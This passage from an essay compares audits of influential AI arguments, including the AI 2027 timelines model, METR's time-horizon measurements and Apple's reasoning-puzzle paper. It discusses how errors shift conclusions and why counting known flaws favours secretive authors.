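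The conclusion was also easier to defend than a number would have been, because "very low" covers a wide range. An error that multiplied the risk by five might not have changed the wording.

### When an error changes the conclusion

| Argument | Who checked it | Time from publication to check | Main problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* timelines model | titotal, then Johnson and the authors | 2½ months | Wrong formula in the code, weakly supported curve | Median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 |
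| METR's time horizons | METR for the fix, Witkin and others for the method | About a year for the fix | Penalty that flattened the curves, uncertain human times | Recent values fell by up to 20%, exponential trend remained |
| *The Illusion of Thinking* | Lawsen, then other researchers | About a week | Unsolvable puzzles, limits on output | River-crossing result overturned, Tower of Hanoi result partly stands |
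| Anthropic's sabotage report | METR | None, as the review came out with the report | Disputed parts of the argument and evidence | Conclusion unchanged |

The size of a mistake doesn't reliably predict how much it changes a conclusion. Lifland's bug, a single wrong formula, moved the median by nine months. METR's mistake affected every system METR had measured but barely changed the main claim. An exponential trend can hold despite large errors, because even a factor of two is only one doubling, while a forecast of a particular year is much more sensitive to error.

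A reader who has found no mistakes can still ask how wrong an input would have to be to change the conclusion, and whether an error of that size would be surprising. For METR's claim of rapid growth, the human times would have to be badly wrong, and much more so for longer tasks. For the *AI 2027* median, changing α from 10% to 5% would have been enough to cause a long delay, and nobody had strong evidence for either value.

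### Did anything about the sources predict the flaws?

Forecasters with good records wrote *AI 2027*, but its model had a bug in a formula that a careful programmer could have got right. Skill at forecasting is not the same as skill at checking code. Many respected people had also seen the text, but they had not necessarily audited it. Gary Marcus, for example, received the full draft and read only a little of it.

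Incentives were a slightly better guide to the errors. The *AI 2027* bug made the forecast date for powerful AI earlier, which suited authors who wanted to warn people, and the unsolvable puzzles made AI look weak, which suited Apple. But two errors would both favour the authors' interests a quarter of the time by chance. METR's mistake does not clearly fit the pattern, because it raised the 50% horizons of the strongest systems while lowering the 80% horizons of nearly all of them.

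Stated uncertainty was the best guide in the two cases about the pace of AI. Anyone who relied on Lifland's personal median of 2030, or METR's warning about precision, would have had little to revise after the corrections. But authors can only warn about problems they have thought of. Error bars would not have helped a reader of the Apple paper, because the problem there was a puzzle that had no solution.

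Publishing code and data allowed other people to find flaws, though it did not prevent the flaws. Without the *AI 2027* code, titotal could not have run the model backwards, only questioned its assumptions.

How authors respond to criticism is further evidence about their reliability. The *AI 2027* authors paid their critics and corrected their website. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the March correction by date in a public log and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* also lists the correction among the organisation's recent publications. These admissions went against their authors' interests, so they are good evidence of honesty.

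Corrections to bugs are weaker evidence that AI Futures Project would give up a central assumption. A bug is hard to deny once someone has pointed it out, whereas the shape of a curve is a matter of judgement. After the critique, AI Futures Project concluded that the accelerating curve had deserved more than its original 45% weight. It gave detailed reasons and may be right, but the audit did not bring the two sides closer on this question.

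### Which arguments get audited

These four cases can't provide a base rate of flaws because people audit arguments that have become influential. titotal says that the original plan was to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but that changed after a video about it had been watched millions of times. The same bug in an obscure forecast would probably not have been fixed.

Auditors also write more about the problems than about the parts that hold up. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title. An audit that finds nothing wrong is less likely to become famous, so most well-known audits will be ones that found a problem.

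Counting only the flaws that critics find makes open authors look worse than secretive ones. Suppose two authors each publish 100 arguments, of which 30 are flawed. The first publishes all the code and data, and critics find 60% of the flawed arguments. The second publishes only conclusions, and critics find 10%. The first author then has 18 arguments known to be flawed and the second has 3, though they are equally reliable.

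A reader who counted known flaws would trust the second author more. For any argument in which critics have looked and found nothing, she should do the opposite. The remaining chance of a flaw is

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

for the first author, and about 28% for the second. The second figure is close to the original 30% because critics had so little to examine.
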